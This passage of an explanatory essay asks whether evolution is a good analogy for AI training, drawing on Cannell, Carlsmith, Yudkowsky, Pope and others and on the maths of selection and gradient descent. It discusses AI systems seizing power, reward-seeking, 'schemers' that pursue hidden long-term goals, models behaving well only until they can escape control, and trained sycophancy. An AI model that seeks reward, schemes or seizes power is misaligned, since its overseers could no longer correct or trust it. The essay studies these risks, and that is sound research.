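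He adds that parents' love is not directed at DNA. If children could move into silicon bodies, few parents would feel that almost everything of value had been lost.

These tests show that people do not maximise the spread of their genes, which the hopeful writers mostly accept. They are weaker evidence about how much people value having descendants. A music lover would also refuse to die and be replaced by a machine that produced as much music as possible. Her refusal would not show that she cared little for music, because the exchange would sacrifice everything else she values.

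Soares's larger worry is that a powerful mind will pursue its values to extremes, where goals that coincide in ordinary life lead to different outcomes. An AI system that valued human happiness only in the way people value their genes might find ways to get what it wanted without any happy humans.

### Two scorecards

Much of this dispute is about whether to measure improvement over the starting point or how much of what was possible was achieved.

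Humans score extraordinarily well on improvement. If there were four million foragers at the start, the population has since grown two-thousandfold. But humans score very badly on share of the maximum. If women everywhere had 11 children, roughly as the Hutterites once did, instead of the present 2.25, the next generation would be nearly five times as large as it will be at the present rate. The actual population would therefore be about 20% of the possible total after one generation, 4% after two and less than 1% after three. Food would run out long before the population could reach those possible totals, but the actual population would be far below even a much lower ceiling.

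In the comment exchange *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, Cannell's opponent makes a similar estimate for the far future. He guesses that even if people align a superintelligent AI with human wishes, the future will contain only about 1% of what selection would have "valued" most. Cannell doesn't much dispute the figure, but he won't call it a failure. He says the largest possible fortune might be $100 trillion, yet nobody thinks a person with $100 billion, only 0.1% of that, has failed to get rich.

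Biology cannot settle which standard of success is right. In *Evolutionary Success* (2023), McShea treats such standards as equal alternatives, so a species can succeed by one and fail by another. A book review, *Hugh Desmond and Grant Ramsey, Human Success*, mentions another standard, how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs do far better than humans by this standard, because they have existed since the Ordovician period, which ended more than 440 million years ago, and humans have existed for only about 300,000 years.

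For AI, the choice should depend on what people hope to get. Someone who wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as it can hold would regard getting 1% of that as a terrible loss. But most people hope only that humanity survives, lives well and keeps control of its future. A world that achieved this could be very good and still fall far short of every maximum. So Cannell is right that share of the maximum is the wrong test of whether AI will be a catastrophe. As he says, the standard warning is that AI will kill everyone, not that the future will fall short of the best possible one.

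Improvement over the starting point is also the wrong test, because a species can grow in number without gaining any control. One of Cannell's readers points out that by total body weight, cattle are even more successful than humans, because people breed them for food. Few people would want AI to make humanity successful in that way.

The genes have survived in enormous numbers, but the programmer has no control over what people do next and could not stop them if they decided to replace their DNA. Human history therefore gives some reason to hope that a maker's interests can survive a mismatch, but not that the maker will remain in charge.

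### Many systems or one

Cannell's explanation for humanity's success might also apply to AI. Some people want no children and others want ten, but these differences average out, so the species can do well even if hardly anyone cares much about reproduction. He expects many AI systems to share power, so the odd goals of any one of them would matter less.

Cannell is much less optimistic about a single system that takes over. He compares it to a medieval person who suddenly gains magical powers and remakes the world to suit himself. He puts the chance that humanity's genes would still do reasonably well at between 50% and 90%, and admits that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

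Averaging helps only if the systems go wrong in different ways. Suppose that the goals of *n* systems each miss the developers' intention by a typical amount σ, in directions that cancel out on average, and that any two of the errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the group's average goal is then

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent, the combined error of 100 systems is a tenth of a single system's. If the correlation is 0.5, the combined error is still about 71% of a single system's, and adding thousands more systems hardly reduces it. People differ in their genes and life experiences, but AI systems may be copies of one network, or may come from a few companies that use similar data and methods, so their errors could be highly correlated.

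### Must different values end in disaster?

In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) assumes for the sake of argument, despite some doubts, that present methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives, and asks whether disaster would follow. His case for hope does not depend on how well humans have served natural selection.

In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith agrees that catastrophe might follow for one kind of system, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign". This is an AI that people would trust to shape the whole future without accepting correction. It would search a huge range of possible futures for the one it rated highest, so a small error in its values could ruin the result.

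But on the usual argument, even a system with perfect values would take over, because it could do more good with more power. People would still have lost control, even though the system's good values might make the result pleasant. This is one reason Carlsmith prefers systems that follow instructions and refuse power. He thinks such systems need a much looser match with human values.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with pictures of cats. An image classifier can label new, ordinary photographs well enough for practical use, even though it does not recognise cats quite as people do and can be fooled by a carefully altered picture that no person would misread. Finding the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, because the search will tend to find images that the classifier wrongly rates as very cat-like. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like labelling photographs,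 because the system has to recognise which actions are off limits, not find the most obedient action imaginable.

He also imagines two AI systems, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty". The two concepts lead to the same behaviour throughout training and testing, and differ only in certain other cases. If the first system is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second may also be safe, provided that schmonesty rules out those lies too. Similarly, two honest friends may disagree about strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in an emergency.

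As goals, sex and grandchildren were as hard to tell apart as honesty and schmonesty until contraception separated them. Whether honesty and schmonesty would also separate depends on how unfamiliar the system's new situations are. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to be in radically new situations all the time, simply because it has more options. Carlsmith thinks the change could be much smaller if developers do most of their training and testing at the level of ability the system will have in use.

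Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a system with many drives is likely to have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and that this drive will always give it a use for more matter and energy. Arithmetic supports the first claim if the drives are numerous. If a system has 100 drives and each has an independent 2% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is about 87%.

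Carlsmith replies that a system can have a reason to seize power and still have stronger reasons not to. An insatiable drive would be enough to lead a system to take over only if doing so had almost no downside for it. That might be true of a system far more capable than everyone else, but it is less likely for the moderately superhuman systems that Carlsmith hopes will help with safety research.

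Some unintended drives might even be easy to accommodate. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers a system that wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers could simply give it the score, as long as they had not caught it behaving dangerously and getting the score did not make it less useful or more ambitious. A system that can get what it wants this easily has less to gain from fighting its developers.

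It is still hard to build a system that pursues difficult goals and also respects limits. Suppose a company tells a system to make as much money as it can over ten years without lying. If its aversion to lying is too weak, it will lie when enough money is at stake, but if the aversion is too strong, it may be so careful to avoid accidental falsehoods that it becomes useless. Even with the right balance, it might find a harmful plan that involves no lies, or build a second system that has no aversion to lying. Carlsmith points out that these problems would arise even if the system's idea of honesty matched ours exactly, so strange values are not their main cause.

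Pessimists think he is looking at the wrong kind of evidence. One reader of the essay argues that a system that only wanted reward would also behave well as long as it could not escape control, and that nobody should be surprised if it stopped once it could. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* describes a wider divide. One side sees that neither people nor today's language models pursue their goals ruthlessly, and the other expects that powerful future systems will.

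Carlsmith takes the possibility of such deception very seriously. But while there is an argument that a small error in a sovereign's values would ruin the future, he knows of no good comparable argument that a small error in a system's reasons for refusing power will usually lead it to seize power. He also thinks strange drives make a system's behaviour harder to predict. He wants researchers to use safer, less capable systems to find a better way of building AI before anyone has to depend on such drives in a superintelligence.

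## What selection and gradient descent share mathematically

The warning and the hopeful reading both depend on AI training resembling natural selection in some way that matters. Part of the resemblance is exact, because some of the algorithms that train AI systems follow the same equations that biologists use to describe how selection changes a population.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, working in London, published a formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Give each type in a population a trait value *z* and a fitness *w*, and let a bar stand for an average over the population. Then

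Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of fitness times trait, minus average fitness times average trait. It is positive when types with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Biologists call this part of the equation selection and the rest transmission. In the transmission part, Δ*z* is the difference between a parent's trait value and its offspring's, and E is an average over parents. If offspring copy their parents exactly, transmission is zero.

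Suppose a population has three equally common types.

| Trait value | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 33.3% | 44.4% |

The average trait value is 1 and the average fitness is 1.5. The product of fitness and trait value averages (0 + 1.5 + 4)/3, or about 1.83, so the covariance is about 0.33. Dividing by the average fitness gives about 0.22, so the average trait value rises from 1 to about 1.22. But if every offspring's trait value were 0.25 lower than its parent's, the transmission term would be −0.25 and the average would fall to about 0.97, even though selection favoured high values.

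This calculation doesn't depend on what the trait is or why the fitter types have more of it. A trait spreads if it is correlated with success, even if it doesn't cause the success and nobody wanted it. If *z* is the thickness of an animal's fur and the winters are cold, thick fur spreads because it keeps animals alive. If *z* is the darkness of the fur, and dark animals also happen to resist a parasite, dark fur can spread just as fast.

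The equation also holds for every population by algebra alone, even one that a flood has thinned at random. Each type's fitness is an input, so the equation can't predict whether those values will stay the same. If they did, the average in the example would rise again to about 1.41 in the next generation.

### Hitchhiking traits in a language model

The same formula applies to a language model in training, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. Their population consists of every possible pair of a prompt and an answer, and a pair's share is the probability that it occurs. When training changes the weights, some answers become more probable and others less. The ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, written ω, takes the place of fitness. This ratio always averages 1, because probabilities add up to 1, so there is no need to divide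 by it:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω Δ*s*)

Here *s* measures how much of the trait an answer shows. If 40% of answers flatter the user, and an update makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely, the covariance is 0.08 and flattery rises to 48%. Transmission is zero for any trait that a reader can see in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. A pattern of activity inside the network is harder to track, because the same text may produce a different pattern after an update. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers above the one they were measuring.

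A hitchhiker is a trait that the reward does not target but that training makes more or less common anyway. The first test case was small enough to calculate exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined each answer's reward, and the trait only tended to accompany high or low quality. The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The trait became more common when it accompanied high quality and less common when it accompanied low quality.

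Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt also mentioned an answer someone else had suggested. The model earned reward only for correct answers, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a test. The covariances, summed over the updates, closely matched the change the researchers measured separately.

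The match shows mainly that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance, since the equation itself had to hold. How far the trait spread is more interesting. Following suggestions itself raised the model's reward, because a suggestion that is right half the time beats a random guess among four options. The habit was a proxy for being correct, as sweetness was for nourishment.

Soubki and colleagues' example from biology raises the same difficulty. They present the male long-tailed widowbird's tail, which is about half a metre long, as something that accompanies fitness without adding to it. Yet in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra lengths of feather to some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. Covariance doesn't show whether a trait contributes to fitness or only accompanies it. To find out, someone has to change the trait and see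 what happens, as Andersson did.

### The replicator equation

The Price equation follows the average of a trait, while the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, follows the share of each type. If type *i* has share *xᵢ* and growth rate *fᵢ*, then

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ* (*fᵢ* − f̄)

Types that grow faster than average (*fᵢ* > f̄) gain share, and slower ones lose it. The replicator equation is a special case of Price's covariance. If the trait is belonging to type *i*, scored as 1 or 0, its average is the type's share, *xᵢ*, and its covariance with growth is *xᵢfᵢ* − *xᵢ*f̄.

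In reinforcement learning, actions can take the place of types. Suppose a system chooses among a fixed set of actions, taking action *a* with probability *pₐ* and earning an average reward *rₐ* for it. The system keeps an adjustable number *yₐ* for each action, and its probability of taking the action is proportional to e^*yₐ*. Ordinary gradient methods raise each number in proportion to the slope of expected reward, which works out as

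*pₐ* (*rₐ* − r̄)

A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not by how much it changes the numbers behind them. This removes the factor *pₐ*, so each number rises at the rate *rₐ* − r̄, and the probabilities then follow

d*pₐ*/d*t* = *pₐ* (*rₐ* − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with reward in place of growth. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the equivalence for a system that stores a separate number for every action in a table. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form in an idealised version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, provided the system correctly estimates how good each action is.

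Ordinary gradient methods keep the extra factor *pₐ*. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a warped version of the replicator equation. The main effect is that rare actions spread much more slowly. Suppose one action always earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative averages 0.5. If the better action starts at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 1.5 times as long to reach 50% under the replicator equation, and more than 9 times as long under the ordinary gradient.

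The extra factor also separates actions that earn equal reward. The replicator equation keeps their ratio fixed, but Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary gradient, if two actions both earn the highest reward available, the one that started out more common keeps increasing its lead. For example, let actions A and B always earn reward and action C never earn it, with starting probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. By the time C has fallen to about a quarter of 1%, A's lead over B has grown from 2 to 1 to about 11 to 1. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer". A habit from pretraining may therefore become dominant partly because it was already common.

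Real networks depart further from the equation because they don't store a separate entry for each action. They use the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others, including answers to prompts that were not in the training data. In a table with separate entries, learning about one prompt does not affect the answers to any other. The exact equivalence therefore holds for systems that cannot generalise, while the dispute about learned goals is largely about how systems generalise.

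### Random mutation and the slope of the loss

If random changes to a network's weights are small enough, keeping the ones that help moves the network, on average, in the same direction as gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2020) shows this for a very simple kind of evolution, which makes small random mutations to the weights of a single network. It keeps a mutation that lowers the loss, and sometimes keeps one that raises the loss, with a lower probability the more the loss rises.

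Suppose a model has one weight, and mutations move it up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. If the slope of the loss is 2, an upward mutation raises the loss by 0.02. Suppose selection keeps such a mutation with probability e^(−10 × 0.02), or about 82%, and keeps every downward mutation. The weight then falls by about 0.0009 per attempted mutation on average. If the slope is 1, selection keeps about 90% of upward mutations and the weight falls by about 0.0005. Doubling the slope therefore makes the weight fall 1.9 times as fast, or 1.99 times as fast if mutations are a tenth of the size. In gradient descent, doubling the slope would make it fall exactly twice as fast.

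The correspondence is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, but Whitelam and colleagues also observed it in simulations with mutations of finite size. Each run wanders randomly around the path gradient descent would take, and the average over many runs follows that path. So the randomness of mutation does not by itself make selection a poor model of AI training.

We can learn little about speed from this result, however. In a network with a billion weights, typically only about one part in 32,000 of a random mutation's length lies along the slope. The model also leaves out most of biology. It has one network instead of a population, no sexual reproduction, a loss that never changes, and mutations that act directly on the weights instead of on a genome.

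Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, has looked for a more general connection. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), Frank described a deeper unification of selection with statistics and learning as an open problem, and named reinforcement learning as a subject that might eventually be part of it. Ten years later, Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, used Price's partition to write many methods in a single form:

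change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the push towards better performance. The metric determines how much change a given push produces in each direction. The bias covers changes from other sources, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and the noise is random change.

In a population, the metric is the pattern of inherited variation. Suppose selection favours larger birds with a force of 1 and exerts no force on beak length. If both traits have an inherited variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, body size rises by 1 and beak length still rises by 0.5. In plain gradient descent, the metric is the step size, which is the same for every weight, so a weight with zero gradient does not change. But any behaviour depends on many weights, so behaviours can still change together, as correct answers and obedience to suggestions did in Soubki's experiment.

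Frank's form is useful for comparing two methods because it shows where they differ. It is weaker as support for the evolution analogy because it also covers Bayes' rule for revising beliefs given evidence and Newton's method for finding the lowest point of a curve, which is no basis for predicting an AI system's goals.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers would like to know in advance which traits will accompany reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a framework for analysing this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with six colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework lets researchers measure and compare the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, instead of trading verbal arguments about them. If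 developers knew which pressure was making a misaligned trait more common, they could change that part of the training and not merely suppress the behaviour afterwards. Van der Weij and colleagues report that the framework held up in tests on different training pipelines and model sizes.

It predicts that, if the total amount of computing is fixed, training in more varied environments should favour strategies that work in all of them. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means pursuing whatever the grader will score highly.

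As a simplified example, suppose a model trains for 100 rounds, divided equally among several environments. Each environment has a trick that works only there, such as a phrase that one grader scores highly, while reward-seeking works everywhere. At the start, each trick is 100 times as common in its own environment as reward-seeking is. Every round multiplies the odds of whatever works in that environment by 1.1, and any gain for reward-seeking carries over to all the other environments.

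| Environments | Rounds that favour each trick | Rounds that favour reward-seeking | Final odds of reward-seeking against a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 53 to 1 |

Each row uses the same amount of training. With one environment, reward-seeking never catches up with the trick, because every round that helps reward-seeking helps the trick equally. With ten environments, reward-seeking wins easily. But 100 rounds can multiply the odds by at most about 13,800, so a strategy that started with odds below about 1 to 13,800 would still lose, however varied the training was.

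An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to take over. The boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by roughly the same factor.

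The prediction depends heavily on gains in one task carrying over to others. If a model learned to please the grader in coding tasks and had to learn it again from scratch in customer service, reward-seeking would just be a set of tricks specific to each task. Language models do transfer a good deal between tasks, so the assumption is reasonable, but experiments have to establish how well this particular habit transfers. Researchers also have to measure directly whether varied training makes the largest commercial models seek reward, because evidence that the framework describes how trait rates change does not yet show this.

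Like reward-seeking, carefully doing what the user asked usually earns reward in every environment, so variety should favour it over local tricks too. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the grader rewards the wrong thing in 5 rounds out of 100, and a reward-seeking model earns the reward in those rounds while a sincerely helpful one does not. On the figures above, this multiplies the odds of reward-seeking against helpfulness by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. With the same error rate over 1,000 rounds, the factor is about 117. A grader that is nearly always right can still strongly favour reward-seeking if training is long enough, so finding the grader's mistakes may do more good than making training less varied.

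### What the equations take as given

In the replicator equation, a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Soubki and colleagues found the same in their smallest experiment, where a trait that no answer displayed could neither spread nor decline. Selection needs variation to act on. Mutation supplies it in nature, and pretraining on text by all kinds of writers supplies most of it in language models. A language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, but training cannot reward an answer so rare that the model never produces it. Soubki's arithmetic training used 12,800 answers per run, so a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would have had only about a 1.3% chance of appearing even once in a run.

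Geodesic concentrates on the state of a model just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. If the equations correctly describe how traits spread, developers may have their best chance to address an unwanted trait while it is still too rare for training to reinforce.

Two traits that earn the same reward are a harder case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares a system that wants whatever gets its behaviour reinforced with a "schemer", which seeks reward only as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Both have a single goal that applies everywhere, and both can score perfectly. Redwood Research suggests that the schemer's extra reasoning, which would lead it to stop seeking reward when that no longer served its goal, might weaken because training never uses it. This is plausible, but it depends on how networks store reasoning, which the covariance between trait and reward does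 not describe.

The equations also track a trait only under the conditions of training. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated what this leaves out in a small experiment. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labeled A and refuses if they are labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions are identical under both labels. At first, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers and never mentioning the names.

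Alice took over almost completely, as the replicator equation would predict. Accuracy on the A questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero. The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, since only the label had changed.

In another experiment, the characters responded to the year attached to a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved the model's performance on tasks from that year but left it poor on those from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on the latest tasks would see progress every year without learning how it would perform on the next year's tasks.

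Barzdukas and colleagues put these characters into the model deliberately, so the experiments show that such failures can happen, but not that they are common in ordinary training. The mathematics would be the same for characters that arose by accident. Suppose a third character, Carol, answers every question correctly under either label. Carol and Alice earn the same reward on the A questions, so the replicator equation would leave the ratio between them unchanged, while the ordinary gradient would favour whichever was already more common. The B questions could not affect either result because they were not used in training.

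## Genes build a learner, while training sets the network directly

Although the equations of selection apply equally well to genomes and to a language model's answers, a genome doesn't hold a person's values in the way that a network's weights hold whatever goals an AI system has. Natural selection changes which genes are common. Genes build a brain that can learn and that finds some experiences rewarding, and a person's values form as that brain learns over a lifetime. Gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. This difference is the most serious objection to the structure of the analogy, and even some people who are very worried about AI accept it.

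### How genes influence what people want

Genes build taste receptors for sugar and brain circuits that respond to sweet, fatty food with a burst of reward, but no gene makes anyone want ice cream. When a child tries ice cream, the circuits respond, and she becomes more likely to repeat whatever she did to get it. Another child with the same genes who has never tasted ice cream doesn't ask for it.

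Friendship may develop in a similar way. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short account from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. When a friend smiles, a person's reward circuits respond, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke. Many such events leave a lasting influence on the person's decisions, which Pope and Turner call a "shard". On their theory, human values consist of shards, each active only in some situations.

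Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes could hardly work except by building a learner. Suppose a developer wants an AI system to value trees. The system will learn what a tree is, but nobody can say before training which weights will hold that idea, so nobody can write code in advance that finds it and attaches a desire to it. Genes face the same obstacle because they have to lay out a brain before it has learned anything. They can connect reward to a detector for cute faces, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye develop in predictable places. Turner thinks they can't connect fear to the thought of death, or reward to the thought of one's family.

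Turner argues that ideas don't form in a consistent enough place in the brain for genes to target them there. The brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the idea of a person would miss it, yet blind people still care about others. Turner put the chance that genes can reach several interesting ideas directly at under 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

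Readers of the essay suggested ways around the obstacle. A newly hatched gosling first follows its mother because a crude inborn detector picks out a large moving thing nearby. It then learns what she looks like and follows that image instead. Genes can also affect what people notice. Some research suggests that people pay extra attention to snake-like shapes and so learn to fear snakes easily, though the fear itself is not inborn. Long before brains existed, organisms had chemical controls for energy and damage. Genes could connect a new brain to those controls, so that the animal would care about hunger without any inborn idea of food.

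These mechanisms suggest that genes can influence values more precisely than Turner allows. But they all tie a desire to a simple cue that usually accompanies what matters, so a gosling that sees a person first may follow the person instead of its mother. None of them lets genes make people want more copies of their genes.

Experience shapes even what people see. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. American students judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer. The illusion had no measurable effect on San foragers in the Kalahari. Growing up among the square corners of modern buildings may cause the illusion.

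### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence fits into about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of it is repetitive, and it has to provide for the rest of the body as well as the brain. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells whose strengths change as a person learns. That is about 16,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, so genes could not specify the strength of each connection even if they did nothing else.

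| | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets up the learning | The genome, about 775 megabytes | The training code, usually much smaller |
| What guides the learning | Reward circuits and errors of prediction | Reward and errors of prediction |
| What stores the results | About 100 trillion synapses | The weights, of which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion |

Selection also adjusts the genome only once per generation, or about 12,000 times in the 300,000 years since *Homo sapiens* appeared. A language model that reads 15 trillion word fragments in batches of 15 million is updated a million times, and each update uses a separate slope for every weight. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that selection could add only a few bits to the human genome per generation. At five bits per generation, 12,000 generations would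 add 7.5 kilobytes, or about three pages of text. In some models that include sexual reproduction, selection could add much more, but still far less than gradient descent can store in hundreds of billions of weights.

Yudkowsky and Soares think direct training is a reason for pessimism, though it might seem to give developers far better control than natural selection had. They argue that our ancestors had to look like good friends before they were clever enough to work out when betrayal was safe. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to lying, so the simplest way to produce a creature that looked like a good friend was to produce one that was. A large network can hold a vast number of separate conversation patterns, so it could sound friendly without being friendly.

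This is a good reason not to assume that the more direct method is safer, but it is less convincing as an explanation of human friendship. Lions have roughly as much DNA as people do, and male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention. If a small genome were enough to produce loyalty, far more animals would be loyal, so the way our ancestors lived probably mattered more. A network with room for shallow patterns will not necessarily fill up with them either, since gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some extent.

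### People compared with their own rewards

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly a person's range of abilities. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that to predict how such a system's goals will relate to its training, we should compare people's values with the signals from their own reward circuits, not with fitness. Once we know how someone's brain learns, what it finds rewarding and what has happened to that person, we learn nothing more about their values from the brain's evolutionary history. If an engineer built an identical brain and gave it an identical life, it would end up with the same values.

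Human learning also gives researchers more to study than human evolution does. Humans evolved only once, under pressures that nobody knows in detail, but billions of people are learning now, and researchers can run experiments with them. Pope roughly estimated that 60% of the evidence on how goals relate to training came from human learning, 4% from human evolution, and the rest from other sources, such as economics and machine learning. After learning more about deep learning, he shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also considers human learning a better guide than evolution, but not as good as experiments on language models.

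Human values look much less strange when compared with the rewards that formed them than when compared with fitness. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that she would get rid of them if she became very powerful. But he doesn't think people simply maximize reward. Most people would refuse to press a button that would stimulate their reward circuits as strongly as possible for the rest of their lives but kill someone in their family. They learned to love their families through reward, and now care about them more than about reward. Similar independence from reward could be good or bad in an AI, depending on what it had learned to care about.

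The billions of people are less informative than their number suggests, because they have similar reward circuits and learn in similar ways. They mainly show how values vary with experience, not how they would vary with a different kind of reward. Children who grow up among kind people mostly become fairly kind, but they start with some capacity for sympathy, and nobody knows how to write that into a training objective. Pope accepts that humans are a tiny sample of possible minds but replies that human evolution is an even smaller sample of possible training processes.

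The usual version of the analogy treats our ancestors' environment as the training and modern life as the test. Pope objects that nobody alive today learned anything in that ancestral environment. Each person starts learning from scratch, so an ancestral forager and a modern accountant are like two systems that learned from different data, and it isn't surprising that they behave differently. By contrast, an AI system that behaved well in training and badly in use would be a single system in two situations.

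This is a fair description of ice cream, but it fits contraception less well. A woman born in 1930 was 30 when the pill arrived, and had already formed her wishes about sex and children without it. Many women her age took the pill, and the connection between sex and births weakened within a single lifetime. Their wishes remained recognisable, but they could now have the family they wanted and then avoid further pregnancies.

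Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds Pope's point discouraging even if it is right. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he notes that if people's values depend so much on what they learn from, the goals of AI systems may depend just as much on the details of their training. Companies keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, so good results with one system may be weak evidence about the next.

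### Why human abilities grew so fast

Pope argues that human abilities leapt ahead because people could pass on what they learned, which other animals lose at death. This explanation also rests on the difference between genes and learning. He assumes that a brain updates twice a second, which he considers a low estimate. Over a generation of 20 years, that makes about 1.2 billion updates, while the genome updates once. If only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned reached later generations, culture would still have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genes did.

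These are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on their accuracy. If only one part in a million survived, culture would still have been about 1,200 times as fast, provided that one update to a brain adds at least as much information as one generation of selection.

To repeat this, an AI company would have to deliberately choose among many learning systems with a slow outer process, give each system about a billion times as much computing as the outer process used, leave the systems unsupervised, and delete each one after a single round. Researchers have tried milder versions, including a method in which an outer process looks for a starting point from which a network can learn new tasks quickly. Pope reports that the inner learning in this method used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer process, and that later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly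 all of the inner learning.

Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because the clowns use landmines as hubcaps. He says other carmakers can learn almost nothing from the explosions. Mowshowitz replies that if such a company had also built the world's best cars and come to dominate the market, that would be well worth knowing.

Mowshowitz has a better argument about evidence. If civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximize their descendants, we would probably find this somewhat reassuring about AI, so the actual history should make us somewhat more worried. The logic is sound, but the effect may be small. Suppose a sudden leap in AI abilities is 20% likely if Pope's explanation of the human leap is correct, and 60% likely if the human leap had a cause that AI shares. If we are 80% sure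 of Pope's explanation, we should put the chance of a leap in AI at 28%.

There are reasons not to be much surer than that. Young monkeys learn by watching adults, so some learning could pass between generations long before humans existed. Fire, language and trade may each have mattered as much as better teaching. One reader of Pope's essay also asks why the later jump to farming and complex societies happened if people had already been passing on knowledge for a very long time.

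AI abilities could also grow quickly for other reasons. Pope discusses AI systems that do AI research, which is now happening, and systems that collect new data for their own training. He expects a smaller jump than the human one, because AI training has no billionfold reserve of wasted learning to draw on. Mowshowitz thinks both processes closely resemble culture, since they let existing systems improve the training of later ones. He argues that many fast copies of a capable AI researcher would speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Researchers will learn more about this by measuring how much AI speeds up their work than by studying human prehistory.

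Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether alignment methods would keep working if AI capabilities grew rapidly. Pope lists eight methods and eleven recent improvements in how developers build and train models, and expects no improvement to break any of the methods. For instance, a method for training a model on people's preferences should still work when developers change how much data the model learns from. Mowshowitz counts this as some evidence, but points out that all these methods work on systems of similar ability, while he worries about much more capable ones.

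The speed of supervision may matter more than either writer's estimate of the leap. Pope says that selection doesn't correct a person who learns something that lowers fitness. Mowshowitz answers that it does limit whole cultures, but slowly. Monastic communities, for example, were limited in size because they had few children. Selection kept culture roughly in line with reproduction when culture changed slowly, but it can't keep up with modern culture. Developers who check a system every few months could have the same trouble if the system starts changing itself every few hours.

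### Ev's surprises

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he still expects AI systems to end up with goals that surprise their developers. He imagines Ev, who designed the human brain and comes back after 100,000 years. Ev stands for AI developers, a lifetime of learning stands for training, and adults stand for finished AI systems. Her absence stands for a time when such systems invent things and act without detailed human approval.

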